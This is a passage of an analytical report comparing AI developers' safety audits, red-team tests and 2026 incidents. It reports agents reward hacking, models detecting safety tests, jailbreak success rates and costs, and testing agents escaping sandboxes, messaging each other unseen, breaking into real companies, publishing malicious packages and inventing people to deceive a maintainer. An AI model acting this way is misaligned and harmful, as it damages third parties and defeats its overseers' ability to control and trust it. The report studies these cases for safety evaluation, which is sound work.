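Five companies appear in both audits, and they rank in the same order except that Meta scores one point higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's. Stelling and colleagues credit Meta with more explicit threat scenarios and find more discretionary wording in Google DeepMind's framework. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from fully independent audits, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six domains, though its own reviewers did the grading.

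### How often Chinese developers publish test results

SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Press coverage of the review reported that only nine models had safety results at launch. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, gives the totals behind that number. The two middle rows below are calculated by subtraction.

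| What the company had published | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A safety result for that specific model, by launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Such a result, but not by launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Some safety disclosure, but no result for that model | 13 | 1.5% |
| No safety disclosure | 813 | 94.9% |

SemiAnalysis counted publications, so it would have missed any tests the companies kept private. The total also averages about 95 releases per company, or one every three weeks, so most were probably minor versions or small models with little power to cause a catastrophe. A count of flagship models alone would be more informative. All nine companies are Chinese, so the count does not show whether American or European developers publish more. It does cover six companies that the Future of Life Institute left out, including Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in early December.

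One of the nine has since become more open. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The policy sorts new models into three tiers, which 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, described in detail:

- If a model is less capable in the relevant risk area than the strongest existing open-weight model, DeepSeek may publish its weights after ordinary safety tests.
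- If it matches or beats the strongest open-weight model but not the closed frontier, it needs further analysis, strict safeguards and approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people.
- If it matches or beats the closed frontier, DeepSeek will publish it only if tests show an ample margin below its limit for acceptable risk.

DeepSeek will test models intended for open release as downloaders would run them, without the filters that protect its own service. But if another company publishes a stronger open model, a DeepSeek model in the middle tier drops to the lowest one, even though it is no safer than before.

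The index had given DeepSeek a failing grade on safety frameworks partly because the company had not published one. If reviewers now raised that grade to a D, the same as xAI's, DeepSeek's overall score would rise from 0.47 to 0.64. Publishing a single document would almost close the gap with xAI before anyone knew whether DeepSeek would follow it.

### Who signed voluntary commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies pledged to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The EU's Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The G7's Hiroshima process asks them to answer a detailed questionnaire about safety, and publishes the answers. The Future of Life Institute recorded where the nine companies stood in June 2026:

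| Company | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | G7 questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed, framework published | Signed | Answered |
| OpenAI | Signed, framework published | Signed | Answered |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, framework published | Signed | Answered |
| Meta | Signed, framework published | Refused | No answer |
| xAI | Signed, framework published | Signed the safety and security chapter only | No answer |
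| Mistral | Signed, no framework published | Signed | No answer |
| Z.ai | Signed, no framework published | No public position | Not based in a G7 country |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not signed | No public position | Not based in a G7 country |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No public position | Not based in a G7 country |

Whether a company has signed is a poor guide to the rest of its record. Mistral signed two of the three and came last in the index, while Meta refused to sign the EU code and came fourth. Reviewers gave Z.ai an F for existential safety, although its head, Peng Zhang, was the only one of the nine chief executives to sign an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely.

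Stelling and colleagues name six companies, including Mistral and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), that signed the Seoul commitments but never published the safety framework they had promised. SaferAI scored only the companies that kept this promise. Counting the six as zeros would lower the median score from 18% to 13.5%. Adding Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had neither signed nor published at the time, would lower it to 10.5%.

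### Whether a low score means little care

Companies may do less than they promise in writing, or more. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document describing a model's tests. On hacking tests, Grok 4 exceeded the danger thresholds in xAI's draft framework, and the final version, published the next month, omitted them. A public promise at least gives outsiders something to check, and California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. But the fine is small relative to these companies' budgets. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Fining companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise as little as possible.

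The Future of Life Institute concedes that when a company discloses little, it often cannot tell whether the company is secretive or careless. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey. Mistral may have given European regulators unpublished documents, since the EU code requires signatories to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office.

Comparing domains that rely on disclosure to different degrees helps show how much silence affects companies' grades. Risk assessment depends heavily on what companies publish about their own tests, and the five American companies average about 1.8 grade points there, while the three Chinese ones average 0. The "current harms" domain relies more on outside benchmarks and reported incidents, and the averages are 1.5 and 1.4. Most of the gap between American and Chinese companies therefore disappears where outsiders can observe more, although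 lawsuits and press coverage may count against American companies in that domain and narrow the gap artificially. Mistral and xAI failed the current harms domain too, so silence alone does not explain their low scores.

A company with good test results has an incentive to publish them, so silence is weak evidence of poor results. The incentive is smaller in China, where developers deal with regulators through filings and security assessments more than through public pledges. The institute gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese law so they could account for this. According to the summary, no binding national rule in China explicitly addressed frontier AI risks, so compliance with Chinese law does not show that a company has prepared for a catastrophe.

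Some criteria suit closed models better. The index gives credit for protections that stop users from removing safeguards through further training, and SaferAI's criteria include security against theft of the weights. A company that publishes its weights can do little to prevent such training, and has no use for security against theft after release. Its lower grade is a fair measure of misuse risk, but a less fair measure of accident risk or of how closely the company supervises its own agents. Openness does not determine the ranking, since Z.ai publishes strong open-weight models and scored higher than xAI.

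The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on AI risk, and it keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether a few harsh graders pulled the scores down. A reviewer who thinks nobody can build such systems safely would probably mark every company down, which affects the level of the scores more than their order. Two indicators are more questionable: whether a company endorsed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and whether it answered the institute's own survey. Both belong to a domain with ten indicators, so if reviewers weighted the ten equally, each would affect the overall score by at most about 0.07 points. That could reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, but not close the 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta. Outsiders can examine SaferAI's judgements more closely, because it published its reasons for all 780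 scores.

### From grades to risk

The audits are good evidence that developers differ widely in what they promise and disclose, and weaker evidence that they differ in care. Converting a grade into a chance of catastrophe also requires knowing how much the risk falls with each extra grade point. Nobody has measured that rate, and the result depends heavily on it. The table applies two made-up rates to the nine scores in the index.

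| Effect of one extra grade point | Lowest scorer's risk compared with the highest scorer's | Lowest scorer's share of the summed risk | Lowest five companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | 5 times | 19% | 76% |
| Cuts the risk to a tenth | 214 times | 34% | 95% |

At either rate, the five lowest companies together create most of the risk. But if the companies' risks add up, removing the very lowest company's risk would still leave 81% of the total at the first rate and 66% at the second.

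The companies' models are not equally dangerous, and neither rate accounts for this. DeepSeek had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose its companies in April 2026. Anthropic, which got the best grade, had built Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser. A company with poor safeguards and a weaker model may be less dangerous than a careful company with a model like Mythos.

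The risk also depends heavily on whether a careful company can keep such a model to itself, because no audit would cover someone who stole the weights. The institute could not grade how much companies spend on protecting their weights, because they rarely disclose it.

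## Tests of rival models under the same conditions

Auditors grade what companies write down, but outsiders can also test the models directly. Developers' own test reports are poor for comparing companies, because each developer picks the tests, the settings and the models to compare with, and can leave out bad results. The leading Chinese developers report nothing for most of their releases, as the count in China Economic Review showed.

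Z.ai placed the coding ability of GLM-5.2, the open-weight model it published in June 2026, between those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Later testing by CAISI, the US government's testing centre, ranked it lower. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% on a private software test that CAISI had written. It also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. On a well-known public test, the gap to Opus 4.8 was only 12 points. Z.ai had published no results for hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to attacks on agents.

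A shared test gives every model the same tasks and the same scoring. If the tasks are too easy or the grader is too harsh, the scores tend to shift together, so the models' ranking is more reliable than any one score.

### How often agents cheat

In early December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public record of its own tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, and one of them measures reward hacking, which is cheating by an agent: it satisfies the measure of success without doing the task as intended. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios, worked out the share of runs in which the agent cheated in each scenario, and averaged the 25 shares. It keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The results include:

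| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

With 25 scenarios, each can add at most four percentage points to the average. An agent that always cheated in two scenarios and never in the others would score 8.0%, and so could one that cheated occasionally in all of them. A single scenario could account for the difference between OpenAI's two models, but the difference between Gemini 4 Neon and Grok 4.7 would require at least eleven.

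The cheating rates of Google's three models span 54.8 percentage points, slightly more than the 50.1 points between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7. But the ratio between the two rivals is larger. Grok 4.7 cheated about 64 times as often as Astra, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as Neon. Flash belongs to an earlier generation, so part of the gap between it and Neon may be progress over time. However, Hydrogen also cheated more than twice as often as Neon, and the tracker dates its reports on those two models only six days apart.

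A single score for a developer can therefore mislead. Google DeepMind came third of nine in the Future of Life Institute's audit, but it also released the model with the highest cheating rate in these tests. How often a developer's customers encounter cheating depends on which of its models they use. If they gave 90% of their tasks to Flash and 10% to Neon, the agents would cheat on about 57% of all tasks.

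A low cheating rate may also reflect capability rather than care. A more capable model can finish more tasks honestly and so has less reason to cheat, which may be part of why the newest models do well. Cheating on an ordinary task is also far less serious than a catastrophe. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the argument that the same habit would do more damage where more is at stake. That is plausible for accidents, since an agent that fakes a passing result on a small program might do so on a safety check. But it has little bearing on misuse, where the danger comes from a model that does exactly what its user wants.

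The two worst scores belong to closed models, but open-weight models cheat too. The security research firm Irregular tested Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, in October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that the model broke instructions to get those answers. Irregular used different tasks from Gray Swan, so its findings don't show where GLM-5.3 would rank among the models Gray Swan tested.

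Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to get past models' safeguards without knowing which model they face. Of the 24 models in the late November contest, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break, with 0.3% of attempts succeeding. The easiest was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia's open-weight family, at 11.4%.

### What it costs to defeat the safeguards

An attacker can try repeatedly, so a low success rate per attempt can still mean a high chance of eventual success. On Gray Swan's own test of requests for help with chemical weapons, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent and nobody closed the attacker's account, fifty attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once against Neon and a 51% chance against Astra. A measure of how much work an attacker needs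 is therefore more informative than the success rate per attempt.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI, an AI research nonprofit in Berkeley, describes running the same automated attacks against four leading models, using several hundred thousand prompts in all. The requests sought help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber attacks. FAR.AI looked for reusable methods that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, and estimated in dollars what it would cost an attacker with the same tools to find one.

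Finding a method that worked in every area cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Grok 4.5, a method that worked for cyber attacks alone cost $24. FAR.AI found no method that worked in every area for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the two strongest models, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. That is at least 240 times the cost for Grok 4.5, the weakest model.

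The $14,000 figure is a lower limit that reflects how long FAR.AI searched, and the true cost could be far higher. The estimates also assume an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models expert help multiplied the number of working methods by about ten. An organised criminal group could easily pay $14,000 once and reuse the method until the developer noticed and blocked it. Strong safeguards of this kind deter people with little money or patience more than they deter a state or a gang.

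### Whether attackers move to the weakest model

FAR.AI argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so overall security depends heavily on the weakest frontier models the attacker can reach. It qualifies this worst-holder rule by adding that the attacker may give up, or attract enough attention to be caught, before finding a model that complies.

The qualification leaves careful developers some influence. Suppose an attacker tries four services in random order, not knowing which two are weakly guarded, and each failed attempt on a well-guarded service carries a 20% chance of getting caught. The attacker then succeeds 87% of the time. If one of the weak services improves to the level of the good ones, the figure falls to 74%, and if both do, it falls to zero. Most of the protection comes from fixing the last weak service, as the worst-holder rule implies, but the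 rest comes from the chance of being caught at a well-guarded service first.

That vigilance helps only while attackers have to search for the weakest service. An attacker who knows which one it is can go there first and succeed every time, and a public leaderboard provides this information. FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks but made the ranking public. Publishing the ranking makes sense if it shames developers into improving faster than it guides attackers, and only later editions can show whether it does.

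FAR.AI thinks improvement is achievable because every weakness it found belongs to a known class with an existing defence, and rival developers already use those defences in their own products. It therefore wrote a minimum standard consisting only of measures already in use. SaferAI's "peer ceiling" applies similar reasoning to written promises, but FAR.AI's argument is stronger because two working products passed its test, whereas a promise may never be carried out. FAR.AI goes further and calls security today "a choice, not a limit of technology". That may understate the effort required, since by its own account the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. Tight safeguards can also block harmless requests, which the dollar price of breaking a model does not measure.

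### Counting harmless requests as well

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched a safety index on 1 December that tests 56 models on harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. It includes the harmless requests because a model that refused everything would pass any test of safeguards but be useless. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether refusals hold up when users try to get around them. The score averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

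A single score that combines refusals and helpful answers suits a company choosing a model for its staff better than somebody estimating catastrophic risk. If refusals counted twice as much as helpful answers, a model that refused 98% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 88.7. A model that refused 88% and answered 90% would get the same score, although it would let through six times as many harmful requests.

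The first version of the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as help with weapons and child abuse. It omits deception of users, harmful use of tools and theft of the model, some of which matter a great deal for accidents and loss of control. Nvidia and Microsoft, which make models themselves, helped develop the list of risks published with the index.

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, with any filters in place, and runs open-weight models on its own machines without separate filters. It aims to reproduce what a determined user would face. A company that publishes its weights may therefore score lower than a closed rival whose model has equally good trained refusals. As with the audits, the lower score is a fair measure of misuse risk but understates how well the company protects its own service.

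### Government tests of Chinese open-weight models

CAISI likewise tested GLM-5.2's safeguards by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers, while it tested the American models with the protections in place for ordinary customers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about hacking, even when testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known ways around refusals. But it never refused on ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on software over many steps. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models.

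GLM-5.2 did better when CAISI tested it for hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against it. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the American models.

Poor safeguards matter most on a model capable of serious harm. In July, CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the offensive cyber work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives results from a simulated takeover of a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American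 models' outer safeguards to see their full ability.

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven in ten for the two most capable closed models. At those rates, an attacker would need about ten tries with Kimi K3 and one or two with the best model, so a weaker model with no effective safeguards could be a workable substitute for a stronger one that refuses. However, the simulation had no defenders. On a real network, each failed attempt might alert the defenders, which would make the weaker model a worse substitute.

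The two institutes also used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The table adds Z.ai's published figures for its next model, as reported by the journalists Baptista and Chen. The American average comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Tester |
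|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 32.2% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Top American models, average | 76.2% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Z.ai's figures are not strictly comparable with the others. Even CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 moved from 21.4% to 24% between two reports in the same month. But a rise from 24% to 54% in two months is too large for test settings to explain. It fits AISI's finding that the lag in hacking skills had narrowed from 6–10 months for open models of early and mid-2025 to 4–7 months for GLM-5.2.

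Z.ai acknowledged the danger of GLM-5.3 before anyone else had tested it. The company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen reported that it also planned to limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, but this cannot restrict anyone who has downloaded the weights.

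In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI (now listed as CAISSI on the website of its parent agency, NIST) judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Twelve days later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. This is weaker evidence than a neutral test because Anthropic sells a competing product. However, FAR.AI had independently found Claude Fable 5's safeguards hard to break, and CAISI had already found that GLM-5.3's predecessor did not refuse hacking requests.

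GLM-5.3 was still behind the frontier models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model. For the other ten, an attacker in the autumn of 2026 would have needed either more help or a better model, and the closed developers' refusals still gave some protection. Fasano and colleagues add that defenders can use GLM-5.3 as well.

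### Limits of testing released models

All of these tests cover models that have been released or soon will be. They reveal little about a developer's most advanced internal model, which matters most for loss of control. A company could earn an excellent score for its product and still supervise its own agents badly.

Models may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reported that the research lab Neo Research had found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro could recognise tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing a test to nearly matching American ones in a few months. Differences in this ability can change how models rank as well as what they score. Suppose two agents each cheat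 on 20% of the tasks they don't recognise as tests and on none of those they do. If one recognises 90% of tests and the other 10%, their measured cheating rates will be 2% and 18%, though they behave identically in use.

Which model looks worst depends on the trait. GLM-5.2 resisted all the public hijacking attacks but refused none of the tasks that involved building an attack, so it would rank well on hijacking resistance and badly on refusals. Safeguards matter most for judging the risk of misuse, while cheating and hijacking are the relevant traits for accidents.

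Even an accurate score for an open-weight model describes only unaltered copies. Holders can remove the trained refusals, so CAISI treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

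## Which developers' models have caused serious incidents

The best-known cases of 2026 in which models broke into real outside systems involved Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, the four companies that the Future of Life Institute grades highest. If low care were the main source of danger, the companies with the worst audit grades should have the worst real-world records instead. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before anyone had publicly tied these cases to the companies, so the cases did not affect the grades.

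### OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were supposed to work separately and offline on 898 hacking problems, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, but they found a way onto the internet, left messages for one another and searched other companies' systems for answers. Of the problems they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

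The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The agents then returned to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the answers but wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found them.

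OpenAI missed early signs. One of its teams noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board, and testing resumed. A security alert led OpenAI to the agents on 19 July, 68 days after the first message.

Several other cases came to light later. In May, agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with about 2,000 packages and tried to steal access keys, according to researchers cited in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026). The library had to suspend new registrations. OpenAI said the agents' tasks were benign. In June, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). The Wikimedia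 Foundation also found OpenAI agents editing its wikis and sending hundreds of thousands of data queries, according to a running list of such cases by the software developer Willison (2026).

### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents from a review of 141,006 test runs. The company added a fourth in September. In every case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

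- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of customer or business records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
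- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic first judged these incidents to be closer to operational failures than alignment failures, but after rerunning parts of them, it called the models' behaviour misaligned. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated, but it kept attacking when researchers added evidence that the surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what it had done.

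### The British test, Meta and Google

AISI, the British institute, had similar trouble when testing other organisations' models. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in late July, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' filters against hacking off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

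Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs (21% of its 43) and GPT-5.6 Sol for one (3% of its 35). The gap between those rates may be misleading because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The other five models made 44 runs without taking any such action.

Meta's Muse Spark broke into one company and altered its internal systems, according to OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026). Little else is known about the harm because Meta's statement was "very brief and vague" (Huo, 2026, *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*). Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May and reportedly took no information (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*). Google said that Gemini ended each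 intrusion once it determined that the company was real.

### Wide harm and steps towards catastrophe

xAI, which has a failing grade, is better known for what it released to the public. In July 2025, after xAI changed the instructions of its chatbot Grok, Grok praised Hitler in posts on the social network X. Around the New Year of 2026, X users had Grok turn photographs of real women, and some children, into sexualised images without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot.

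Grok's images hurt far more people than all the break-ins combined. But even many more such images would not amount to a single catastrophic incident as California's law describes it. Each image harms the people it shows, and xAI could stop more from being made by restricting the tool.

The break-ins did little damage, but they included several things that a loss of control would require. OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment on their own, worked together against their developer's wishes and went unnoticed for weeks. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's test tried to deceive real people. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) therefore treats the Hugging Face case as a sign of worse incidents to come.

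The Grok incidents are some evidence about how careful xAI is, because a company that releases an image tool with weak limits may well be careless with a more dangerous product too. But they say little about how close anyone has come to a catastrophe. The known case that came closest was OpenAI's, and OpenAI has the second-highest grade of the nine companies.

### Stronger models

The pattern is probably not a coincidence. If companies' records had nothing to do with their grades, there would be a one in 126 chance that the four with known break-ins were exactly the top four of nine.

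The top-graded companies also have the strongest models, and some of the break-ins took great skill. OpenAI's agents combined several previously unknown flaws. But the Claude models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and Gemini guessed a password in one of its three intrusions. The early Opus 4.6 had managed a break-in by January 2026. Open-weight models follow closely in hacking ability, so the best of them could probably have done something similar by August. Greater ability explains the Hugging Face intrusion well, but it does not explain why no simpler break-ins are known to involve models from developers just behind the frontier.

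More capable models do not necessarily behave worse. Anthropic simulated the exercise in which Mythos 5 had published its package. In the simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

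### Riskier tests

The incidents at all four companies involved the same testing contractor, Irregular. It built the exercises in Anthropic's four incidents, and its errors also gave Gemini and Muse Spark access to the internet. In another Irregular test, an OpenAI model broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. The cases therefore have a common source, like a fault shared by many copies of one model, and are not four independent signs of carelessness.

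Running such tests is part of being careful. A developer that never checks whether its model can hack will avoid this kind of accident but will know less about what it is releasing. Testers also remove protections on purpose to measure the model's full ability. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Mitchell thought talk of agents "going rogue" drew attention away from the people who had set up the tests.

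The developers still bear some responsibility. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections beforehand and watching the runs live could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Irregular's errors explain why the models had the opportunity to attack real companies, but not why so many of them took it. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the research organisation Apollo Research, argued in the same article that similar behaviour at several developers suggests a problem that is hard to fix rather than a quirk of one company's training.

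Risky hacking tests explain OpenAI's record less well. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic with the Hugging Face case, in which an agent found its own way to the internet. If OpenAI's description of the tasks is right, the RubyGems attack did not come from a hacking test.

### More disclosure

Companies that look for incidents and disclose them will appear to have more. Anthropic eventually searched about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that an automatic scan had flagged. The two affected organisations it reached after its first search had not noticed the incidents. Without that search, Anthropic's record would probably look much cleaner.

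But the leading companies did not disclose everything promptly or willingly. The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* made Meta's case public. The table covers nine of the main cases but leaves out agents' misuse of public wikis and web forms. It gives the months in 2026 when each incident happened and when the public learned whose model was involved.

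| Case | Happened | Developer named | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, early Opus 4.6 | January | September | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, other three incidents | From April | July | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, RubyGems | May | September | Outside researchers |
| Google, three companies | May | September | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June | September | Australian government |
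| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July | July | OpenAI, five days after Hugging Face reported an intrusion |
| AISI's test | July | August | AISI |
| OpenAI, website in Irregular's test | By August | August | OpenAI |
| Meta, one company | By August | August | The Information |

Developers were the first to reveal their own part in only four of the nine cases. Google had known about its three intrusions since July, but thought they did not need to be disclosed because Gemini had stopped and done no harm. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to report the Medicare breach (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026). OpenAI conceded to an Australian inquiry that its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

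Outside investigators sometimes see only part of the evidence. According to Fortune, OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July in the Hugging Face case. That left out the warnings in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. Anthropic's agreement with METR covers transcripts from outside the periods of its incidents.

The law firm Pinsent Masons relays a suspicion that the developers were staging a stunt to show off how powerful their models are. A company can gain from a reputation for powerful models, but that motive fits badly with Google's silence and Meta's vagueness.

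Victims can expose a developer that doesn't disclose an attack, as long as they can tell who attacked them. The maintainers of RubyGems saw their attack as it happened, but four months passed before anyone publicly connected it to OpenAI. If the agents of a less closely watched developer carried out a similar attack, the victims might take it for ordinary crime. An intrusion as large as the one at Hugging Face would be harder to miss, so the lower-graded companies have probably not caused many on that scale.

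### Incidents without a count of use

The incident lists also don't record how many tasks each company's agents carried out, so they can't be used to calculate incident rates. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, another developer that made only 1,000 comparable runs would have a 96% chance of no incident. Even at ten times the rate, the chance would be 65%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of a low incident rate unless the company has run a large number of tests.

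Comparing rates can also mislead if the conditions differ. In AISI's exercise, about one run in twelve led to unsanctioned actions, almost 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first review. But AISI had given its agents open access to the internet and, in some runs, a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, so most of that gap reflects the exercise more than the models.

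The lists also don't show a trend. Disclosures became frequent after 21 July largely because OpenAI's announcement led others to search old records, and some of the incidents they found were months old.

The three explanations leave it unclear how high-graded and low-graded companies compare. Riskier tests explain the cases that involved Irregular, and stronger models explain much of what happened at Hugging Face. Nobody can say how much disclosure explains without knowing what the other five companies would find if they searched as thoroughly as Anthropic did. The incidents do show that a company can get a good grade for its written policies and still have serious lapses in practice.

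### Whether reckless developers are too incompetent to be dangerous

The least careful developers might never build anything very dangerous, because training a frontier model takes disciplined engineering, and a company that neglects testing and security may be bad at the rest of the work too. The audits and tests offer some support for this. The three companies with the best grades also have the strongest models, and FAR.AI found the best safeguards on the two strongest models it tested. Money may explain this pattern, since a rich company can afford both a safety team and a lot of computing power.

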